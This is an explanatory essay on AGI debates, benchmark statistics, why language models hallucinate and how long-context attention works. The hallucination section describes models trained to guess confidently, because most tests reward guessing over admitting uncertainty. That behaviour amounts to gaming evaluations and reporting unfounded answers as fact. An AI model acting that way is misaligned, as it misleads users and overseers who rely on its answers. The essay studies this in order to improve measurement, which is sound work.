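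LeCun's other argument, based on what machines still cannot do, is better. Speaking in Seoul in October, he pointed out that no robot can do a task without training for it and that no car can drive itself anywhere a person could, which is known as level 5. A teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), LeCun thinks that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics because they are predictable sequences, while most of the real world is much harder to predict.

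One could object that the teenager has had more than 15 years of practice at seeing and moving, which would count as prior knowledge in Chollet's formula. LeCun would agree, since his point is that people, unlike language models, get this knowledge from the world.

In a 2022 paper, LeCun proposed a design that does not try to predict every detail. If someone pushes a cup off a table, such a system should predict that the cup will end up on the floor, but not the shape of every broken piece. One part of the system turns camera input into a compact internal description, and a second part predicts how that description will change after a given action. A planner then uses the second part to test sequences of actions and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

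IT之家 connects LeCun's view with a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who argues that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius. Zahavy wants AI to simulate a body in a virtual environment to gain some physical intuition before it derives formulas or writes code. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence against the claim about creative leaps, at least in fields where a computer can check the result, but they are not evidence about physical intuition.

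If LeCun is right, language models would still have the main gap even if they made fewer false statements and used longer texts. For example, a model could recall every fact about cups and still not know how to carry a full one.

### Marcus's case for explicit symbols

Gary Marcus also wants world models, but he wants them to store facts and rules as symbols that a system can look up and combine, much as algebra combines *x* and *y*. "The cup is on the table" and "unsupported objects fall" would be separate entries that a person could read and correct. In LeCun's design, the same knowledge would be spread across numbers set by training. Marcus wants to join symbols to neural networks, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI.

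He draws on psychology and linguistics to argue that intelligence is more than "mere statistical mimicry," in a passage that a reader quotes on Marcus's blog. On this view, models make false statements because they have no explicit record of the facts to check their sentences against. LeCun could accept a cure for hallucination as a useful repair, but a complete cure would suggest to Marcus that the model had become a different kind of system.

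A small experiment gives the hybrid approach some support. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a system with no neural network, which searches for the short program that best explains a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's competition, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, better than either system alone. The hybrid was cheap, but the winner of the 2026 competition scored far higher.

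In December 2025 Marcus was still calling language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). After GPT-6 Astra wrote compact notes on the rules of unfamiliar games, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product was building and using symbolic world models. He described his reaction as very tentative and said the key question was how robust the ability is. He expected plenty of problems on open-ended real-world tasks, and the best results where answers can be checked. He also complained that OpenAI had disclosed little about how the system works, which made him less confident about what it can and cannot do.

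The notes support Marcus's belief that explicit rules help a system plan, but a language model wrote them, which counts against the idea that language models cannot produce such rules. Marcus could reply that a model working from written symbols is already a kind of hybrid. That may be true, but then many of today's agents are hybrids too, and the argument that the industry is building the wrong kind of system is much weaker. His doubt about robustness is harder to answer, because the games are far more predictable than real work.

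### The ten tasks

Marcus has also committed himself to a test. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set ten tasks and agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence of generality:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot, and answer questions about it without making anything up.
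2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language description, or by talking with a user who is not an expert.
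7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. Tasks 7, 8 and 9 allow little or no human involvement. Using a separate system for each task would not count, though some tailoring is allowed. A panel of judges will decide what was feasible at modest cost, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, so a task can count even if nobody has tried it.

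When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. According to AGI Society, he cited the tasks again in response to Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived. The judges have not ruled, but AI now seems to have succeeded at at least one of them.

Task 10 seems closest to done. Claude Fable 5.2 has already completed this task for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof is far longer and harder than most. The bet requires success on all 20 papers, so it tests consistency more than difficulty. For task 9, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof within a week of Marcus's post, but the judges would have to decide whether solving a problem people had already stated is "paradigm-shifting".

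The evidence is more mixed on games and code. Leading models now do well on ARC-AGI-3, but its games are small and wait for the player to move, while "almost any new video game" includes fast ones. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines on MirrorCode, a test in which a model must recreate a program without seeing its code. Epoch AI thinks the hardest tasks in the test would take an engineer months without AI. But copying a program whose behaviour is already settled is easier than working out what a non-expert wants, and a program that passes the tests can still have bugs.

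Making fewer false statements and using long texts better would help a system most with the tasks involving the film, the novel, the obituaries and the legal briefs. If it did those four tasks reliably, and the judges also accepted its games, code, discoveries and proofs, it would reach eight without writing a prize-winning book or screenplay. This is the only test of generality so far in which these two improvements could decide the result.

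Eight is a high mark, though. Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need experts and four push the limits of the most capable people. Someone who could do all the ordinary and expert tasks would score six. A reader commenting on the post similarly objected that prize-winning books and discoveries verge on superintelligence. A score of eight would be strong evidence that a system is general, but a lower score would be only weak evidence that it isn't, since nearly every person would also score below eight.

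### Whether results settle the matter

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply to critics of the machine that results count, however a system produces them. The history of such criticism gives them some support. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling* that most of the flaws Marcus had listed in earlier models had quickly disappeared in newer ones. Marcus granted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

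Marcus's reply is defensible, but if every corrected error leaves the underlying problem untouched, no list of corrected errors can count against his view. The ten tasks are useful because they commit him to particular results by a particular date.

Still, the mechanism matters for predicting how a model will do on tasks that nobody has tested. Test results are enough to establish what it can do now, but predicting where it will fail next is harder without knowing how it works, just as it is harder to predict how a bridge will handle a new load without knowing how it carries weight. LeCun's and Marcus's arguments are best read as predictions about where models will fail. So far, LeCun's prediction about driving and household robots has held up better than predictions about what language models would never do with symbols.

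### The view that there is no threshold

In their 2025 essay "AGI is not a milestone," Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that no level of ability would cause sudden effects. Their argument does not depend on predicting that models will fail. A nuclear test is a milestone because everyone can see the explosion and its consequences follow at once. If a company announces AGI, however, hospitals and other customers still have to adopt the system, which takes years whichever definition the company used. The announcement therefore gives businesses and governments nothing to act on.

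The events of September 2026 fit this argument fairly well. Brockman's and Huang's statements made headlines, but OpenAI's contract with Microsoft no longer depended on AGI. It had until April, though, which shows that people can attach consequences to a threshold by agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also weaker for work that needs little adoption, since an AI system could speed up AI research inside one company before hospitals adopt it.

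*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, an essay also on their site, argues that developers can optimize for anything precise enough to be a benchmark. Low scores can mislead too, such as when an agent fails only because a website requires proof that it is human. The essay argues for long, messy trials, such as one in which Claude agents built a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) able to handle the Linux kernel. Such trials show what a system can do in one setting, but they are hard to repeat and produce no number to compare with a threshold.

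Ben Recht told Science News that continuing to focus on imminent AGI could muddle people's understanding of the technology and obscure its present effects. He was also unimpressed by the first ARC-AGI puzzles: "There's nothing about ARC that's general. It's so specific and weird." This is fair about the coloured grids alone, but it applies less well to the whole series, because the later games test exploration and planning, which the grids do not.

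Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares reaching AGI with driving into a region whose borders are vague. A family driving from New York to Iowa ends up in the Midwest, but no sign tells them where it begins, and somewhere in Ohio they could argue about whether they had arrived. The comparison explains why sensible people can disagree about Astra, but it does not imply that AGI is not a real category.

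### What correlations between tests can show

Whether general intelligence is one thing at all is partly a statistical question. Factor analysis, the method behind Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, asks whether a single common factor could explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Here is an invented example with three tests, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated:

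| | Algebra | Vocabulary | Map reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Map reading | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

Principal component analysis, a closely related method, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. When three tests all correlate with each other at *r*, that sum captures (1 + 2*r*) / 3 of the variation. One number per person therefore captures 87% of the variation when *r* is 0.8, but only a third, the same as any single test, when *r* is 0.

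In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute applied this method to language models. He treated each model as a test-taker and collected published scores on 14 tests for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. More than half of the scores were missing, so the main analysis uses 19 models that each had results on the same five tests: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science.

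One factor captured 90% of the variation, compared with 40 to 60% in typical studies of people. Part of this reflects progress, because later models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%. The share also fell between periods. It was 92% for seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% for seven released in the following six months. He attributes this second drop to developers specializing their models and adding tools.

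He then removed the common factor itself to see which tests still went together:

| Pair of tests | Correlation without the time trend | Correlation without the common factor |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic and coding | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Competition mathematics and graduate science | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| School arithmetic and graduate science | 0.47 | −0.80 |

Arithmetic explains most of the negative correlations more simply than Krakauer's interpretation, which is that models trade skill at one kind of task for skill at another. Once the common factor is removed, the remainders of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on some tests must be below it on others. With five tests, this alone pushes the average correlation to about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The two pairs of tests that stayed positively correlated are more informative,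 since they suggest one group of tests for hard reasoning and another for routine procedures.

Even that grouping is tentative, because when Krakauer compared his results with 10,000 shuffled copies of the data, only the common factor stood out from chance. The sample also includes no models from 2026.

The common factor does not show that models are generally intelligent. It describes differences between models, so it can be strong even if all of them are weak. It also cannot detect an ability that every model lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new memories, and a test on which every model scores zero cannot correlate with other tests. The factor also does not supply a threshold for general intelligence. On Krakauer's scale, GPT-4 scores 58 and GPT-4o scores 86, but 100 is only the score of the best model in the sample.

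### Generality without intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose to drop the word "intelligence" from testing altogether. They separate three assumptions behind tests of it:

- Generality: a system should do well across many tasks.
- Stability: some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence.
- Realism: intelligence is a real property inside the system that explains its success.

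Dhar and colleagues argue that only generality is necessary. They imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains the robot on all three sports. Another decides in advance that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The last looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports and cannot find one that fits their conflicting demands. The example illustrates the position but is not evidence for it, because Dhar and colleagues decide how each robot turns out.

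Their data show that models with higher scores on the first two ARC-AGI tests are not always the ones people prefer on LMArena, a site where users vote between two answers. This seems to conflict with Krakauer's strong common factor, but the two papers use different tests, and voters also reward style. Krakauer also treats the factor as a summary of scores and does not claim that it is a real thing inside a model.

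In their simplest formula, a model's generality is its average performance over an environment of tasks. Someone still has to choose which tasks belong to the environment and how often each one comes up, and those choices are open to the same dispute as Hendrycks and colleagues' weights.

Their second measure describes how success falls as tasks get harder. It is 1 divided by the spread of a model's successes over levels of difficulty, so a model that succeeds on easy tasks and then declines cleanly counts as more general than one with scattered successes. The formula can also give a more capable model a lower score. If one model solves everything up to difficulty 1 and another solves everything up to difficulty 4, the first scores about 3.5 and the second about 0.4, although the second can do everything the first can and more. The measure therefore makes sense only alongside a separate measure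 of the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve.

### Distance without a border

It is possible to get closer to a place whose border is vague. The family driving to Iowa is closer to the Midwest in Pennsylvania than in New York, wherever the border lies. Similarly, the models of late 2026 are closer to general intelligence than those of 2023 on every test in dispute. They handle a wider range of tasks, learn unfamiliar games, and complete longer and more varied paid work. Someone who rejects the threshold can still accept that models have made this progress.

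It is harder to say how far current models still have to go, because different tests of intelligence give different distances. The best model is most of the way to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, while the best published result on the Remote Labor Index is still success on fewer than one project in six. For a time in 2023, the models' abilities nearly rose together, so the choice of test mattered less. Now that they no longer do, a single figure for the distance to AGI mostly reflects which test its author prefers.

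## Factual reliability: why models make things up and what fixing it would change

"Hallucination" covers several faults with different remedies. The tenant who asked about subletting could run into three of them:

- **Not knowing.** The model lacks the current local law, because the law changed after training ended or was too obscure to learn.
- **Not knowing that it doesn't know.** The model states a plausible rule as fact when it should abstain.
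- **Misreporting a source in view.** The lease is in the context window, and the model still gives the 30-day notice period as 60 days.

A gap in a model's knowledge does little harm if the model flags it, but an overconfident model makes a false statement instead. The misread lease is a different kind of error, because the model had all the information it needed.

Researchers make a similar distinction. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates factuality errors, which contradict real-world facts, from faithfulness errors, which contradict the supplied text or instructions. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos Preview model separately for "factual" and "input" hallucinations.

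A model can also learn something false, such as a popular misconception that its training text repeats. Abstaining more often when uncertain would not help much with these errors, because the model is not uncertain about them.

### Where false statements come from

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025; revised version in Nature, April 2026) gives the most developed explanation, with one part for each stage of training. The first part shows that a base model, which has only learned to predict text, would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none.

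The proof turns the model into a judge of truth:

1. A base model assigns a probability to every possible statement. Anyone can therefore use it to sort statements, by calling a statement valid if its probability is above a cut-off and an error if it is not.
2. Give this judge a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them random errors, and count how many it sorts wrongly.
3. The model's own rate of false statements must then be at least 2*m* − *v*/*e* − *δ*. Here *m* is the share the judge sorted wrongly, *v* is the number of valid statements and *e* is the number of possible errors. *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is at the cut-off.

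A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. Training on text prediction pushes *δ* towards zero, because a model with a large *δ* could predict better by rescaling its probabilities. For birthdays, *v*/*e* is also small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the main remaining term is 2*m*. The judge sorts spellings well because they follow patterns, and the model rarely misspells. But the judge cannot recognize a birthday it has never seen, because birthdays follow no pattern, so the model makes dates up.

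Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often this happens. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on the list is about 20%. In the same way, facts that appear once indicate how many others never appeared.

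The full theorem subtracts small corrections, which lower the 20% floor to about 19% for a perfectly calibrated model with a billion training examples.

Other errors have different causes. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because it received the word as four tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counted them correctly by spelling the word out. Models have also often invented references to books and articles. The birthday explanation fits these errors badly, because most publications are mentioned many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

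The minimum rate of hallucination does not apply to every possible system. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says some hallucination is guaranteed, whereas Kalai and colleagues call it inevitable only for base models. Their view is better supported, because the proof assumes a calibrated predictor of text, and later training can change a model so that this assumption no longer holds. The database program can answer very few questions, though, so avoiding hallucination may mean giving up breadth.

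### Why later training leaves them in place

The second part of the explanation is that most tests of AI reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure then earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so it scores best by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave some, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with minor hallucinations.

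Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer far more often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, the usual headline figure.

Human ratings can also encourage models to make things up. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes that people who compare answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones. A reward model trained on their choices then rewards confidence whether or not the facts are right.

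On multiple-choice questions, the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities were a good guide to when it was likely to be wrong. Reinforcement learning made the released model less well calibrated.

This evidence shows that the incentives favour guessing, but not how much of today's hallucination they cause. Three of the 2025 paper's four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote it, and a developer doesn't have to train its models on the score that leaderboards publish. Public tests and developers' choices therefore each explain part of the problem.

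### The scoring rule that makes doubt pay

The proposed remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Choose a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when the model's confidence, *p*, exceeds the threshold, *t*, so the model should answer only then. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2, an error that the Nature version corrects.) At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 90% confidence, it is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so the model should answer.

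Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that the American SAT once used. The new proposal is to state the penalty in the question itself, in the established tests that developers compete on. How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the stakes. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts making up the meaning of an acronym, which does little harm, with making up the weight limit of an elevator. A model given the penalty can adjust when it guesses, as students do when they know how an exam is marked.

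The Nature article tests this on four models from 2025, using SimpleQA. Merely stating a penalty of 1 point improved every model's average score per question:

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

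Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the rule has practical limits. Users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a model that behaves well when told the penalty for a wrong answer may still misjudge an ordinary request. Sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained also leaves no place for useful hedges such as "I would guess 1987, but check".

### What a "hallucination rate" measures

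AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is the main public test that counts wrong answers against a model. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

The test produces three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer or answered only partially. It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the answer.

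People easily mistake this rate for the share of all answers that are false. Take two invented models, each with 100 questions:

| | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 55 | 86% | 86% of 45, or about 39 | 16 |
| Model B | 45 | 36% | 36% of 55, or about 20 | 25 |

Model A answers more questions correctly but gives nearly twice as many false answers. An 86% rate does not mean that 86 of its answers were false.

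The rate can also rise when a model improves. If a model has 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions, its rate is 12 out of 21, or 57%. If it then learns the answer to one of the questions it abstained on, its rate becomes 12 out of 20, or 60%, even though it gives no more wrong answers than before.

This quirk affects Artificial Analysis' main index of AI ability, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination a weight of 5%. In the example, the extra right answer adds 0.10 points to the index through accuracy and subtracts 0.14 through the hallucination rate. Including hallucination in a leading index is still a step towards what Kalai and colleagues want. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an earlier revision of the index added AA-Omniscience and dropped three tests, including a general-knowledge test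 that gave no credit for expressing doubt.

A developer's own hallucination rate can measure something different from a benchmark's. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% within hours. The same edit lowered the figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. On AA-Omniscience, Astra's rate was 51%. Both tests show a large improvement over Sol, but the 2% and 51% figures are not comparable.

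### The scores of late 2026

Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero on AA-Omniscience when it came out in November 2025, meaning they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. The top scorer, Claude 4.1 Opus, got 36% of the questions right. Gemini 3 Pro, released soon after, answered more questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

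A year later the top net score is 67, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists for Claude Fable 5.2. The improvement is larger than it looks, because the October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The following table gives results per 100 questions:

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
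| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65 | 22 | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67 | 24 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Revised | 79 | about 12 | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Original | not given | not given | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original | not given | not given | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Original | not given | not given | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Revised | 66 at most | about 4 at most | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Revised | 66 at most | about 4 at most | 4% |

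Most of the counts of wrong answers are calculated from the published percentages. Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% minus its net score of 67 gives about 12 wrong answers. The limits for the Gemini models are inferred from their place on the leaderboard. They gave so few wrong answers that either model would have entered the top three on net score if it had got more than about 66 questions right.

Anthropic's models improved mainly by knowing more. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but only 15th for avoiding hallucination. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones per 100 than Fable 5, so its net score didn't change. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 also guessed more than its predecessor, at a rate 14 points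 higher, but still improved its net score by 7 points. Fable 5.2 is the first of these models to also give far fewer wrong answers, about half as many as Fable 5.1, on a test that is harder for most models.

OpenAI and Google improved more by reducing guesswork. GPT-6 Astra, since replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra, cut its predecessor's rate from 92% to 51% while its accuracy rose by 4 points, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Its improvement therefore did not come from refusing questions it could have answered. Google's rate fell further, from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 4% for two Gemini 4 models in about a year. However, those two models are much less accurate than Fable 5.2, and we can't tell from the scores whether they know less or withhold some answers they could have given.

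Knowledge and caution are different. Artificial Analysis (2026) finds that accuracy rises strongly with size among models with published weights. Caution does not depend on size in the same way. The tiny LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. A model can get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy.

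### How much checking and searching help

A cheap way to catch false statements is to ask twice. In the Nature experiment, each model answered a question two separate times and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. If not, it abstained. The published scores imply these results per 100 questions:

| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, after check | Wrong, after check |
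|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also removed between 3 and 13 right answers per 100, so a developer who added it would rank lower on a test that counts only accuracy. When the question stated the scoring rule, the models with the check scored higher, including under a rule with no penalty.

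Between 9 and 20 wrong answers per 100 went undetected because the model either gave the same false answer twice or wrongly judged two different answers to be consistent. Asking twice works on random guesses because they tend to vary, but it doesn't catch misconceptions, which tend to produce the same answer each time.

Search works differently because it supplies the missing fact. With the right page in the context window, it no longer matters how often a birthday appeared in the training data. In November 2025, three leading chatbots each gave a different wrong meaning for "PGGB", though one good web page would have shown them that it stands for Production Guild of Great Britain.

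Models with search can still make things up, though. An overconfident model may not search when it needs to. Some questions, such as the birthday of a private person, have no answer online, and if only answers earn credit, guessing is still the better strategy when a search finds nothing. Kalai and colleagues therefore apply their argument to models with search as well.

The third problem is misreporting what the search found. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, gives the model the source and checks its answer against detailed criteria. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol on 27%. Giving a model the right document is therefore far from enough to ensure an answer that meets every criterion. These figures do not measure hallucination alone, because an answer can also fail by leaving something out or reasoning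 badly.

Source-checking is meant to address this third problem. Artificial Analysis now applies it to 120 legal tasks, comparing each finished document with the source files. A document that contains one material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This is close to how a law firm would treat an invented clause, and much stricter than a test that averages good and bad statements.

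### What a complete fix would change

If Claude Fable 5.2 kept its present knowledge but always recognized when it lacked an answer, its 12 wrong answers per 100 would become admissions of ignorance, and its net score would rise from 67 to 79. It would still not know the other 21 answers, but its admissions would show the user or the harness exactly which questions to look up.

Better factual reliability matters more in longer work. If 2% of a model's statements are false and the errors are independent, a report with 50 statements has a 64% chance of containing at least one falsehood. The reader has to check all 50, because nothing marks the false ones. If the model reliably flagged doubtful statements, the reader could check only those.

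Stopping models from ever making things up would add at most 4 points out of 100 to their score on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of general intelligence, but it could remove a serious weakness in metacognition from Burnell and colleagues' profile.

### Is calibrated doubt part of intelligence?

People don't fully meet this standard either. Kalai and colleagues mainly compare models to students, who bluff in exams. They add that people learn to express doubt outside school, where inventing someone's birthday soon leads to embarrassment. On this view, people have a sense of when guessing is appropriate, while models are trained as if they were always taking an exam.

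If that is right, calibrated doubt depends mostly on incentives, and several results support this. GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning. Telling models about a penalty made them abstain more sensibly without changing their weights. Asking a question twice revealed uncertainty that was not apparent from the first answer. The rate for Google's models also fell from 88% to 4% within about a year, which is hard to explain if language models cannot detect gaps in their knowledge.

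The below-zero scores suggest the opposite. Those four models were told that they would lose 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, and they still answered too often. Either one instruction was not enough to overcome their tendency to guess, or they could not identify reliably enough which of their answers were likely to be wrong. Only the second problem would be a gap in intelligence as Burnell and colleagues use the term.

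People also learn doubt from rewards and embarrassment, and an ability that comes from training can still be part of intelligence. Whether the ability carries over to new situations matters more than how it was learned. A person who has learned to say "I'm not sure" about history will usually say it about an unfamiliar machine as well, but a model might learn to abstain on short trivia questions and still invent clauses in contracts.

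An experiment could separate these possibilities. Developers would train two copies of one base model on the same material, rewarding one for accuracy alone and the other under stated penalties. They would then test both, at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, on subjects and formats left out of the penalty training, including questions about supplied documents.

If the second copy had as much knowledge as the first and scored above zero at every threshold, poor calibration would be largely due to incentives, and developers could fix it without a new kind of system. If it did well only on familiar kinds of question, the model would lack a general ability to assess whether its answers are likely to be correct. A sample of adults should take the same test under the same rules. If they also scored below zero when a wrong answer loses 9 points, a model's failure under that penalty could not count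 against its having human-level intelligence, though it would still be a good reason to check the model's work.

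## Long-context use: how much of a long text a model can work with

Errors like the misread notice period in the tenant's lease become more likely as the text gets longer. A million-token window holds about 1,500 A4 pages, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*. The best models of late 2026 can find almost any passage in that much text, but they are much more likely to get a conclusion wrong when it depends on every page.

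### How a model reads its context

Language models read by means of attention, a calculation that lets each token take in information from the tokens before it. In each layer of the network, it works roughly like this:

1. The model turns each token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The query represents the information the token needs, the key represents the kind of information it offers, and the value holds the information itself.
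2. The model compares the token's query with the key of every token up to that point. The better the two match, the higher the score.
3. A formula called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. The model multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. The sum becomes part of the token's representation in the next layer.

In the tenant's question, for example, the word "subletting" should give a lot of weight to the subletting clause in the lease.

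For a text of *n* tokens, attention requires *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons, or about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens, 2 million for 2,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. Doubling the length therefore roughly quadruples the comparisons. A large model repeats them many times in each of its dozens of layers. The rest of the model's computation per token is the same regardless of text length. Total computation therefore grows roughly in proportion to length at first, and faster once attention accounts for most of it.

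The model also stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, because it would otherwise have to recompute them for every new token. The stored data grows in proportion to the length of the text. Suppose a model has 60 layers and each layer keeps 2,048 numbers per token, at two bytes per number. Each token then takes up about 246 kilobytes, so a single conversation of a million tokens takes up about 246 gigabytes.

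Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so filling its one-million-token window once costs $8. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a 98% discount for text that the server has already processed. With that discount, if an agent makes 100 calls with a nearly full window, the input costs about $24 instead of $800.

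### Ways to cut the cost

Sparse attention skips most of the comparisons. In its simplest form, the model compares each token only with a fixed number of the tokens before it, such as the previous 4,096. For a text of a million tokens, this reduces 500 billion comparisons to about 4 billion. Information from further back can still reach a token indirectly, because each layer carries it a little further forward, but details tend to get lost.

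DeepSeek's V3.2 model (2025) uses a more selective method. A small component that takes little compute scores all the earlier tokens, and the full calculation then covers only the 2,048 with the highest scores. This works well when the answer depends on a few passages. But if an exception forty pages later scores too low, the full calculation in that layer leaves it out. The method is also poorly suited to questions that depend on thousands of lines, because it keeps only 2,048 tokens at a time.

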